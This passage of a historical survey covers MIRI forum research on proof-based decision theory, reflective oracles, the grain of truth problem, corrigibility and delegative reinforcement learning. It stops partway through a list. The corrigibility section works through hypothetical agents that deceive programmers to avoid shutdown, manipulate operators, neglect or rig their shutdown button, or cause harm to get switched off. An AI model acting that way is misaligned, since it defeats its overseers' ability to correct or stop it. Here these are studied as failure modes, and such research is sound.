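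Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the extra axioms need not refer to the problem. It is enough to add an axiom that PA is consistent, another that PA with the first axiom is consistent, and so on for enough steps. The number of steps still depends on the problem, so no single version of the agent succeeds on every problem.

Fallenstein, Nate Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had proved an earlier version in 2014, during Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI, for agents that search only through proofs up to a certain length. Those agents don't need the extra axioms if the limit is long enough. The three had not published this version when Fallenstein posted the one in provability logic.

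GreaterWrong dates the post with the positive result to 15 November 2014 and the one on evil problems to 10 January 2015. But Fallenstein wrote in the post with the positive result that the one on evil problems had appeared "yesterday". The argument about evil problems clearly came first, so the January date may come from a later edit.

### A program, and predictors that look for proofs

A computer can work out whether a statement in provability logic is true, unlike most statements about proofs. Mihaly Barasz and Herreshoff had written a program that used this to find out which of their prisoner's dilemma agents would cooperate. In February 2015 Fallenstein and Soares extended it to modal UDT. The algorithm took only a few lines of Haskell code, so it was easy to try variations. Fallenstein warned that they had written the code quickly and asked others to check it.

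Such a program can use Kripke semantics, a standard technique in modal logic, to find the answer level by level instead of searching for proofs. At level 0, every statement counts as provable. At each later level, a statement counts as provable only if it was true at all the earlier levels. After enough levels the results stop changing, and these final results are correct.

When the agent chooses between $5 and $10 and considers the $5 first, it takes the $5 at level 0 because "if I take the $5, I get $10" counts as provable there. That statement is false at level 0, so it no longer counts as provable at level 1. The agent then moves on to the $10 and takes it at level 1 and every later level.

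Fallenstein and Soares used the program on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take that box alone. The program's answer differed from the one they had worked out on a whiteboard, and when they rechecked their proof they found a mistake. On this problem, modal UDT takes its default action.

Even if the agent's default were to take one box, it would not get the million. The agent reaches its default only after every search has failed, and PA cannot prove that they all fail. PA therefore cannot prove that the agent will take one box, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

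LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, showed that no other theory in the framework could fully solve this kind of problem. For example, two problems can have the same two actions, *a* and *b*, but the agent gets the good outcome in the first if PA proves that it takes *a*, and in the second if PA proves that it takes *b*. An agent that always takes *a* wins the first, and one that always takes *b* wins the second, but no modal decision theory wins both.

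The proof considers what an agent would do if PA were inconsistent. PA would then prove everything, so all the agent's searches would succeed in both problems, and it would take the same action in each. An agent can therefore take *a* in one problem and *b* in the other only if PA is consistent. If PA could prove that the agent acts this way, it could also prove its own consistency, which is impossible.

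Giving the predictor stronger axioms than the agent removes this obstacle, much as it changes the result in Drescher's "agent simulates predictor". LaVictoire conjectured that a strong enough predictor could always predict what an improved form of modal UDT would do, at least in simple problems. In the improved form, each new search adds the assumption that the previous search's axioms are consistent. The post *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives a counterexample and describes a problem in which the improved agent does worse than one that always takes the same action.

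### "Exploiting EDT"

Fallenstein also used the forum to argue against evidential decision theory (EDT). The usual example against EDT is the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless but an inherited lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Because smoking is evidence of the lesion, an evidential agent that would enjoy smoking abstains, although abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer.

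Fallenstein had long been uncomfortable with using this example to judge an AI. An AI would know its own goals. Once it had accounted for its desire to smoke, smoking would give it no further evidence about the lesion, so it would smoke. Philosophers call this reply the "tickle defence", because the agent can already feel the urge, or tickle, that the lesion produces.

In "Exploiting EDT", Fallenstein presented a case that he and Soares had devised to defeat this defence. It was the original version of the story about the share-trading agent and the honest researcher in their paper on idealized decision theory. Knowing its own goals doesn't help the agent, because whether it receives the researcher's demand for $100 million depends on the decision itself, as the contents of the box do in Newcomb's problem.

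An agent whose policy is to pay loses $100.2 million on average. It gets the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and pays $100 million. In the other 0.4% of cases, the scandal costs it $150 million. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets the message only if there is a scandal, and loses $0.6 million on average. An updateless agent compares these two policies before any message arrives, so it refuses.

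One commenter noted that an evidential agent that knew about the scheme in advance would send the researcher's emails to spam and block the calls, because it would rather not receive the message than receive it and pay. The commenter considered this less pathological than paying, but still an odd way to manage the news.

Another commenter tried to revive the tickle defence. If the agent could foresee that it would pay, it would know that the researcher had foreseen this too, and refusing would no longer be evidence of a scandal. But an agent that plays chicken with the universe can't be certain of its own action in advance. The commenter concluded that such an agent would probably pay after all.

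Unlike Newcomb's problem, the example counts against EDT. The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), but argue that Newcomb's problem cannot establish this objection because some rivals of EDT also take one box. One of those rivals is functional decision theory, a relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

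Functional and evidential agents act differently in cases like Fallenstein's. In a simpler version, *Termite dilemma*, the agent receives a letter asking for $1,000, and termites would cost it $1,000,000. An evidential agent pays because paying is evidence that its house has no termites. A functional agent refuses, so a predictor has nothing to gain by writing to it when its house has none.

### LaVictoire's digest and what came later

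LaVictoire's digest of the forum's work on UDT covers posts up to 19 March 2015. It lists sixteen pieces, including the introductions to Löb's theorem and provability logic. Fallenstein wrote nine of them, and no other author wrote more than two.

LaVictoire called modal UDT "an incredibly fruitful object for further study", but said it was not a perfect version of the philosophical idea of UDT and was not optimal when the environment predicts the agent using proofs. He had been unhappy with the name, because the algorithm failed in cases where an updateless agent ought to succeed, but by then the name had stuck.

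Modal UDT also has difficulty with chance events, because it needs a proof that an action leads to an outcome. Fallenstein's framework can rank expected values instead of definite outcomes, but only if the agent can calculate them exactly. Soares and Fallenstein considered having the agent estimate expected utility on the assumption that it takes a given action. But if the agent is certain not to take that action, the assumption has probability zero, and the expected utility is undefined in ordinary probability theory. Later work on decision theory on the forum used logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

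Work on proof-based agents has continued in game theory. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies versions of these agents with limited proof length. One of them, DupocBot, is essentially FairBot with such a limit. It defects unless it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent cooperates. When *k* is large enough, two copies of DupocBot cooperate, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, even though a short proof seems to have no room for an endless chain of reasoning about each other.

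Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open problem about what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. They wrote the whole framework in the proof-checking language Lean, so that a computer can verify each result. In 2015 Fallenstein and Soares had used a much simpler program to find an error in their own reasoning.

Researchers continued to use the idea of fairness after they stopped using provability logic. Yudkowsky and Soares kept the restriction to fair problems in their 2017 theory, and it is central to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which examines when an agent that can change its own decision procedure will leave it alone. Earlier work on this question used agents that reason by proof, for which Löb's theorem was an obstacle. Demski and colleagues use probabilities instead, following Stuart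 Armstrong's observation that the theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning.

Their first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version of Wei Dai's theory that chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that policies leading to the same outward behaviour are equally good. Any policy that rewrites the agent then has an equally good counterpart that doesn't, so the agent never has a positive reason to modify itself. They call this result "not very satisfying", because an agent that makes all its decisions in a single calculation never has to trust a later version of itself.

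UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, chooses its response to each observation separately, so the question of trust arises. But it can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red.

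Demski and colleagues can therefore prove that UDT 1.0 has no reason to modify itself only by assuming that such coordination failures do not occur. They call this a bold and unjustifiable assumption that the agent believes its own decisions are good, and then look for weaker assumptions. They present all their theorems as preliminary sketches.

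## Reflective oracles and agents that model each other, 2014 to 2016

Modal UDT works on one exactly stated problem at a time and acts only on proofs. That same winter, Fallenstein and others on the forum were also studying Bayesian agents, which start out not knowing what world they are in and learn by updating probabilities. An ideal agent of this kind cannot consider the possibility that its world contains another agent as capable as itself. Fallenstein had promised a solution to this problem in the forum's welcome post.

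### Why AIXI cannot consider its equals

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is the standard model of an ideal Bayesian agent. It acts in an unknown environment and receives observations and rewards. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program could simulate, and each starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit in its shortest description. AIXI shifts weight towards the hypotheses that best predict its observations and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Its prediction method, Solomonoff induction, eventually predicts well in any environment that a program can simulate.

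No computer can calculate AIXI's forecasts exactly, because they draw on infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing anything, and no computer can identify all of those. A computer can only produce estimates that approach each forecast, with no way to tell how close they are. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, so a world that contains an AIXI agent is not among them, and nothing guarantees that AIXI would learn to predict it.

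More computing power does not close the gap. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle, such as whether a given program will ever stop. As Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, if the hypotheses were programs with access to such an oracle, the best predictor for them would need a stronger oracle, and giving the hypotheses that stronger oracle would recreate the problem one level up. The same is true of any oracle whose answers are deterministic.

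Fallenstein thought the problem was the ideal of a perfect Bayesian reasoner, not AIXI's particular design. In *Topological truth predicates*, posted on 15 November 2014, Fallenstein pointed out that such a reasoner may be unsure which world it is in, but has to know everything that would happen in each possible world, including what the other agents would do. Suppose the machines in one of these worlds have an oracle that can predict any machine of the same kind. Someone could then build a machine that asks for a prediction of its own output and outputs the opposite.

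### A truth predicate with room for chance

Game theorists avoid a similar paradox by letting players randomise. In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If neither randomises, the loser would always have won by switching. The only Nash equilibrium is for each player to choose heads with probability 1/2.

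Fallenstein carried this idea over to logic. The post defines a function, θ, that takes two sentences that cannot both be true. It returns 0 if the first is true, 1 if the second is true, and can return any number from 0 to 1 if neither is true. The sentences may refer to θ itself.

An agent choosing between actions *a* and *b* can apply θ to the sentences "*a* has higher expected utility than *b*" and "*b* has higher expected utility than *a*", and take *b* with the probability θ returns. If one action is better, the agent is certain to take it. If they are equally good, any choice is acceptable, and θ supplies the randomness required in games like matching pennies.

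The "topological" condition in the title rules out the liar paradox. A sentence qualifies only if, whenever it is true, it stays true after any small enough change to θ's values. A sentence asserting that θ assigns it exactly 0 fails, because any change to that value would make it false.

Fallenstein's proof assumed the standard axioms of set theory and a further axiom about very large infinite sets. Christiano liked the model but worried that few people would be able to "wrap their head around it" in this form. In a comment, he proposed replacing the logical sentences with programs that toss coins and call an oracle. He had discussed this version with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor the next month, after a MIRI workshop, but it had then stayed in his email for a year and a half. Fallenstein adopted the suggestion in a follow-up post.

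### What a reflective oracle answers

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, summarised the resulting work on 22 March 2015 in *Forum Digest* (2015). The full definition is in a paper from that August. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider programs that can toss coins and call the oracle. A query consists of such a program, *M*, and a fraction, *p*. It asks whether the probability that *M* outputs 1 is greater than *p*. If *M* is certain to stop and output either 0 or 1, the rules are:

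- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

The oracle makes each random choice independently, even when a program repeats a query. A program can find another program's output probability to any precision by trying different values of *p*, without running that other program. Two programs can therefore predict each other without an endless loop of simulation.

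The oracle also handles a program designed to prove it wrong. Suppose a program *M* queries the oracle on whether *M*'s own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, *M* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

If 1 − *q* is greater than 1/2, the oracle has to answer yes every time. That makes *q* equal to 1 and 1 − *q* equal to 0, which is a contradiction. If 1 − *q* is less than 1/2, the oracle has to answer no every time, which makes 1 − *q* equal to 1, again a contradiction. So 1 − *q* must be exactly 1/2. The oracle then answers yes half the time, *M* outputs 1 half the time, and the rules allow a random answer because the probability equals *p*.

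Programs that may run forever need a slightly different rule. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is greater than *p*, and no if the probability of a 0 is greater than 1 − *p*. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes when *p* is below 0.3 and no when *p* is above 0.5, but can give either answer in between. In effect, it divides the remaining 0.2 probability between the two outputs.

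According to Taylor's digest, the forum reached this rule in stages. In Fallenstein's first version, the oracle answered no about any program that did not halt with every possible oracle, which made it awkward to define a form of Solomonoff induction. The later rule made that definition much simpler. Fallenstein also showed that an oracle for programs with one-bit outputs can handle longer outputs if programs query it for the probability of each bit given the bits before it.

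### Why a consistent oracle exists

A reflective oracle has to answer every query correctly, even though its answers affect the programs it describes. To prove that such an oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues used an extended form of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that games have Nash equilibria.

In outline, the proof starts from an arbitrary candidate oracle, described by the probability that it answers yes to each query. This candidate determines how the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which probabilities are correct. For each query, the correct probability is 1 or 0, or any number from 0 to 1 if there is a tie. A candidate is reflective if its probability of answering yes is correct for every query.

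The theorem applies because of the rule for ties. For the self-defeating program, the correct answer is yes if the candidate answers yes less than half the time, and no if it answers yes more than half the time. Without the rule, the correct probability of a yes would jump from 1 to 0 as the candidate's own probability passed 1/2, and the two would never be equal. The rule fills in the jump by making every probability correct at 1/2, including 1/2 itself.

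### How Nash equilibria follow

An agent with two possible actions, 0 and 1, can choose between them with a single query to the oracle. Let *u*₀ and *u*₁ be the expected utilities of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent gives the oracle a program that outputs 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2, and asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2. It is greater exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, so the agent takes action 1 if the oracle answers yes and action 0 if it answers no.

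Two such agents can play matching pennies, with heads as action 1. If the second player chooses heads with probability *r*, the first player wins with probability *r* by choosing heads and 1 − *r* by choosing tails. The formula then gives *r*, so the first player chooses heads if *r* is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. The second player wins if the coins differ, so it does the reverse.

If *r* were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails, making *r* equal to 0. If *r* were below 1/2, both choices would reverse, making *r* equal to 1. So *r* must be exactly 1/2. The second player randomises only if the first is also equally likely to choose heads or tails, so both play the Nash equilibrium.

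Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this holds in general. When agents of this kind know the game and each other's programs, their choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their queries correctly. For every Nash equilibrium of a game with finitely many players and actions and rational payoffs, there is also a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. Fallenstein had pointed out in the comments on the first post that many oracles can produce the same equilibrium, because each oracle also answers queries unrelated to the game. Taylor's digest nevertheless calls the correspondence one-to-one.

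Fallenstein and colleagues also showed how to get from equilibria back to oracles. For *n* queries whose programs each consult the oracle at most *B* times, and only about those same *n* queries, they constructed a game with *n*(2*B* + 1) players in which any Nash equilibrium supplies correct answers to all the queries. Anyone with a method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore build a small part of a reflective oracle.

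An agent with a reflective oracle can treat its opponents as ordinary parts of its environment, like rocks or clouds, so it doesn't need the separate list of players that classical game theory starts with. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used the same approach in a companion paper to define versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI that can be part of the world they predict. Taylor nevertheless wrote in the digest that how an agent should learn about a world containing itself was still an open problem. Taylor's attempt to build a form of UDT with these oracles was unsatisfactory, because the agent acted as if its decision determined only the actions of its exact copies.

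### The grain of truth problem

The agents in the 2015 paper know each other's programs, but most players have to learn how others behave by playing against them. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use.

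This condition is hard to meet, because a Bayesian player is usually more complicated than the opponents it considers. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who is unsure which of these strategies the opponent is using does best by playing one of them too, so two Bayesian players can each have the other among their hypotheses. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, the best response is no longer one of the strategies they consider. Until 2016, researchers knew only small examples that met the condition.

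Leike and colleagues found a much larger class, consisting of everything that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. It includes all ordinary programs. They proved that it also includes the weighted mixture of hypotheses that a Bayesian agent uses to make forecasts, and the best policy for responding to those forecasts. Unlike AIXI, an agent whose hypotheses are the members of this class can therefore give some positive probability, from the start, to meeting another agent like itself.

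No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate one. Their algorithm lists all possible queries and builds a table of answers, adding a query and making the answers more precise at each step. It checks for mistakes by running the programs in the queries for a limited time. If it cannot extend the table without a mistake, it changes earlier entries. There are only finitely many options at each step, so the entries converge to the answers of a true reflective oracle. This is not a practical way to build agents, because there is no way to tell from the algorithm how accurate an entry is.

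A grain of truth is also not enough when the agents don't know what game they are playing. Suppose two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules, and each begins almost certain that it would lose all future reward if it departed from its current plan. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The first wins two rounds in three and the second wins one. Either could win every round by changing its plan, but neither tries because each thinks the risk is too great.

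Leike and colleagues solved this with Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This leads it to try actions that an ordinary Bayesian agent might avoid forever. If all the agents use this method, the probability that a given agent is playing within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1 in any computable environment. The proofs are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

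A later forum post, *attacking the grain of truth problem using bayes savage*, called this the most serious attack on the problem to date. But it pointed out that Thompson sampling gives up reward over long periods before the agents converge, and proposed looking for gentler ways to explore. The agents may also respond badly in situations that never come up, because they learn only about what they experience.

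### The missing proof and the earlier impossibility results

Leike and Taylor later concluded that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Its main theorem was about Thompson sampling in unknown games, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players are Bayesians who know the game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which Leike and Taylor co-wrote, supplied the missing proof. It shows that if the players' beliefs cover every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can compute, their play in a known repeated game converges towards a Nash equilibrium.

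Earlier results seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar had proved that no class of strategies can satisfy several natural conditions at once. One condition is that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the random one gives at least a certain probability. The reflective class breaks this condition because it contains a strategy that goes through a list of all programs and, in each round, does the opposite of what the next program would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one eventually takes an action that this strategy would never take.

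Dean Foster and Peyton Young had a different objection. A rational player in matching pennies randomises only if heads and tails are exactly equally good. If someone adds a tiny random amount to each payoff, the two will almost never be exactly equal, so the players won't randomise and won't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their hypotheses form a countable list, which can't include payoffs changed by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle's answers about programs that never stop are also not fixed, so they can make the two options exactly equal. This answers the objection within their model, but the model excludes the kind of random change that Foster and Young had in mind.

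Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle. The assumption matters because different oracles can select different equilibria. Suppose two people want to meet at one of two cafés and don't mind which. Under one oracle both go to the first café, and under another both go to the second. If they consult different oracles, they can end up at different cafés, each expecting to meet the other. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that assuming a shared oracle may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

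### Choosing a better equilibrium

Slepnev had seen in 2014 that the oracle would have to choose among equilibria. In the comments on Fallenstein's first post, he asked whether the oracle would in effect have to settle bargaining problems, and whether two of these agents would defect in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. Fallenstein answered yes to both, adding that defection was not meant to be desirable. The agents are causal decision theorists, so they defect where two FairBots would cooperate. The post *reflective oracles and superationality* soon discussed whether agents with reflective oracles could do better than a Nash equilibrium.

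*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 3 June 2017) proposed a reflective oracle that selects a good outcome when several are consistent. The usual test is Pareto optimality, which an outcome passes if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. But the oracle handles all programs at once, and for every program with a goal there is another with the opposite goal. Any change would therefore hurt someone, so every outcome would pass. To avoid this, Garrabrant had the oracle ignore the preferences of outsiders. If mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent for two players who refer only to each other, the oracle selects cooperation, even if a third party wants them to defect. This would not help two causal agents in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is their only equilibrium.

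Garrabrant stopped the series because a co-author was turning it into a formal paper. Years later, when a reader who could not find the paper asked about it, Garrabrant had no plans to return to the subject. Others continued the work. *Distributed Cooperation* described a procedure, already known informally at MIRI, for reaching a Pareto-optimal equilibrium with any number of players. The post *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* pointed out that the results on cooperative oracles use a different mathematical setting from the usual results on reflective oracles. It reported translating the existence proof from a space of strategies to a space of functions, which is only part of the way to the usual setting.

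### Agents that predict themselves

More recent work uses reflective oracles for agents that are uncertain about their own behaviour. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. They argued that it would learn to act well if its real policy was among its hypotheses about itself, but they did not construct a set of hypotheses that met this condition. Wyeth and colleagues showed that the reflective class meets it.

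*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar result from concurrent work and introduces a variant of the framework called the reflective universal inductor. It points out that Self-AIXI models itself but not as part of its environment, so it is still not an agent that belongs to the world it reasons about.

Kusum returned to the problem of prediction in 2026. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn a rule as simple as "every second bit repeats the one before". Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown this with a sequence that always obeys the rule, but whose other bits depend on the predictor's forecasts. At infinitely many of the repeated bits, the predictor gives the correct value a probability well below 1.

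A predictor with a reflective oracle does learn the rule. Kusum's proof uses a hypothesis that follows the rule on the repeated bits and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. A program with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so this is one of the predictor's hypotheses. It can outperform the predictor only on the repeated bits, and only by a limited total amount, so the predictor's forecasts for those bits must become almost perfect.

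A normalised form of ordinary Solomonoff induction can also learn deterministic rules of this kind. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether it could learn rules that give only probabilities. Kusum proved that the reflective predictor can learn such rules, but the question remains open for the ordinary one.

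## Agents that accept correction or ask for advice, 2015 to 2018

In the forum's work on proofs and reflective oracles, agents pursue whatever goals they start with, and the researchers don't consider whether those goals are right. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wanted an agent that would let its programmers correct a mistake in its goals. Vanessa Kosoy later worked on agents that ask for help before doing something irreversible.

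### Utility indifference

Armstrong first described his method, utility indifference, in a 2010 paper. He and three MIRI researchers later analysed a version of it in a paper on corrigibility, a name Robert Miles had suggested. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced the paper's release on 18 October, about two weeks before the forum opened, so the forum's members started with a published account of the method's problems.

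Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider an agent with a shutdown button. They want its utility function to meet five conditions:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

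In their model, the agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. The function *U*ₙ measures how well it does its normal work, and *U*ₛ measures how well it shuts down. The obvious way to combine them is to use *U*ₙ if the programmers don't press the button and *U*ₛ if they do.

This works badly even in a simple case. Suppose the agent can either work openly or deceive its programmers. If nobody presses the button, working openly is worth 10 and deception, which takes some effort, is worth 9. The programmers press the button with probability 1/2 if the agent works openly and 1/10 if it deceives them. If a proper shutdown is worth 1, working openly has an expected utility of 5.5 and deception 8.2, so the agent deceives them.

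Making shutdown worth 20 creates the opposite problem, because the agent then gains by getting the programmers to press the button. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it. Balancing the two values at the start is not enough, because an agent that later wins the lottery has more to lose from being switched off.

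Utility indifference keeps the values balanced by adding a correction term, *f*, which depends on the agent's first action, *a*:

*U* = *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button

*U* = *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*) if somebody does

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*]

E is the expected value, given the action and whether there is a press. The first part of *f* gives the agent what it would have expected to get without a press, and the second part subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down.

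In the example where shutdown is worth 1, *f* is 10 − 1 = 9 for working openly and 9 − 1 = 8 for deception. An open agent now gets 10 without a press and 1 + 9 = 10 with one. A deceptive agent gets 9 in both cases. The probability of a press no longer matters, so the agent works openly.

The agent still shuts down properly. *f* is fixed by the time it chooses its second action, so after a press it can get more utility only by doing better on *U*ₛ. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will not accept even a small loss just to make a press more or less likely.

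### A neglected button and a rigged coin

The same balance removes any reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose software that ignores the shutdown button is worth 0.01 more in normal use, but lowers *U*ₛ by 1,000 if someone presses the button and the machinery keeps running. The correction term rises by 1,000.01 to compensate. The agent gains 0.01 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it writes software that ignores the button.

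This fault follows from the method. Until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly like one that cares only about *U*ₙ and believes that nobody will press it, so it would never give up anything to protect its shutdown mechanism. Soares and colleagues see a conflict between their last two conditions, and ask how much normal work an agent should sacrifice to stay controllable. The answer can't be "any amount", since the agent might then waste valuable resources checking its button over and over.

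Acting as if nobody will press the button also leads to strange plans. In another of their examples, the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or first build a small arm that presses the agent's shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, its expected utility without a press is 5. If it builds the arm, the only case without a press is when the coin lands heads, so its expected utility without a press is 10. Shutdown is worth 1, so *f* is 4 for watching and 9 for building the arm. The agent therefore expects 5 from watching and 10 from building the arm, and it builds the arm.

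The arm does not affect the coin, but the agent receives compensation for the good outcome whenever it arranges to be switched off after the bad one. Fallenstein described a more extreme case, in which an agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. Yudkowsky called such a scheme an "infinite improbability drive". An agent that cannot reach its button could instead commit itself to behaving destructively after any bad outcome, so that its programmers press the button for it.

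Soares and colleagues compare this to the "managing the news" for which Lewis had criticised evidential decision theory. They thought a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix it, but considered the problem of the neglected button harder. Even if the two functions could be combined perfectly, the programmers would still have to define a safe shutdown. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping at once, but if it takes the structure down first, it may have to keep running for days.

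### The variants first posted on the forum

Fallenstein's digest of this work, *Forum digest: corrigibility, utility indifference, and related control ideas* (2015), lists fifteen posts from up to 21 March 2015, twelve by Armstrong and three by Fallenstein.

The physicist Max Tegmark had asked whether every way of combining the two functions must fail like the one in the paper. Fallenstein answered that the question was either trivial or incomplete. If "pursue the normal goal until the button is pressed" has the same meaning as in the paper, it already determines everything the agent does, so any other formula produces the same faults. If it means something else, someone must first define it, and no theorem can settle which definition is right.

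In another post, Fallenstein went back to Armstrong's original proposal, which differs from the version in the paper. In the original, the shutdown signal travels through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing, and the agent changes its goal only if the signal arrives. The agent's compensation is what it would expect to get if someone pressed the button and the wire failed. Fallenstein found no way for the agent to rig a coin or a lottery as long as it could not influence the wire, though there was no proof that none existed.

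But once someone presses the button, this agent plans as if the wire will certainly fail, so it would offer a businessperson a terrible bet. The agent promises to have its button pressed and to hand over everything it owns if the signal arrives, and the businessperson pays it ten times as much if the signal fails. The agent considers this a sure win, but it will almost certainly lose everything.

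Armstrong's own posts used different versions of an event that the agent cannot influence. In one, a chaotic random event replaces the ordinary counterfactual in the agent's calculations. For example, an oracle might have a small chance of printing nothing, and otherwise print a prediction of what would have happened if it had printed nothing. Printing the prediction cannot make it come true, because it describes a world in which it was never printed.

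In a second variant, pressing the button only allows the agent to change its own goal. If the agent does so, it gets the usual compensation plus a very small bonus. The bonus gives it a reason to make the change, but also a slight incentive to manipulate its operators into pressing the button. Armstrong argued that the agent would manipulate them only if it would lose almost nothing by doing so.

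He also tried to use the fault that Fallenstein had criticised. In two posts on "false thermodynamic miracles", he looked for ways to make an agent act as though a nearly impossible event were almost certain. A designer who can choose the false belief might use it to control the agent, though Fallenstein's bet shows that such beliefs can lead to large losses when other people find out about them.

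In one of several more posts that had little to do with buttons, Armstrong describes an agent that will learn tomorrow whether to maximise or minimise some quantity, with equal odds. Until then it can only gather resources, which are useful either way. Armstrong hoped to "subtract" this agent from an ordinary one and leave an agent with no drive to gather resources. In a comment on the digest someone, apparently Armstrong, wrote that the subtraction no longer seemed a good idea and that some of the older posts were probably out of date.

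### Traps, and why an agent might need advice

A shutdown button does not help if the agent does something irreversible before anyone presses it. Kosoy took up this problem in 2017 in posts about reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards how to act in an unfamiliar environment.

Kosoy (2019) illustrates the problem in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* with two possible environments. In the first, the agent gets a reward of 1 each round as long as it takes action *a*, but if it ever takes action *b*, it gets 0 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by trying an action, and if it picks the wrong one, it can never recover. Kosoy calls the state with no reward a trap.

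Researchers measure an agent's learning by its regret, the difference between its reward and that of the best possible policy. Most proofs that regret stays low assume there are no traps, or divide time into episodes so that falling into one does not count against the agent later. The algorithms behind these proofs often explore at random, so they eventually fall into every trap they come across. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for an agent that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery.

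Kosoy's solution lets the agent hand any decision to an adviser, such as a human operator. The adviser acts in the agent's place, and the agent sees what the adviser did and what happened next.

Her first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, was online by July 2017. In it, only the adviser can see the rewards, so the agent has to work out what is valuable from what the adviser does. The adviser can make any mistake, but the probability of each one must fall exponentially with the long-term value it loses, and the adviser must be more careful the further ahead the agent plans.

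A reader named Tom asked why the agent would not leave everything to such an adviser. Kosoy answered with an example in which one action leads to a trap, another earns nothing and a third earns 1 each round. The adviser almost never takes the first action but takes the other two about equally often, so it gets only about half the possible reward. The agent watches for a while, then takes only the action the adviser chose most often. Over a long enough period, the agent gets nearly all the reward.

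### One decision, step by step

By October 2017 Kosoy needed much less from the adviser. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, lets the agent see the rewards for itself. Its adviser has to meet two conditions:

- The adviser never takes an action that destroys value in the long run.
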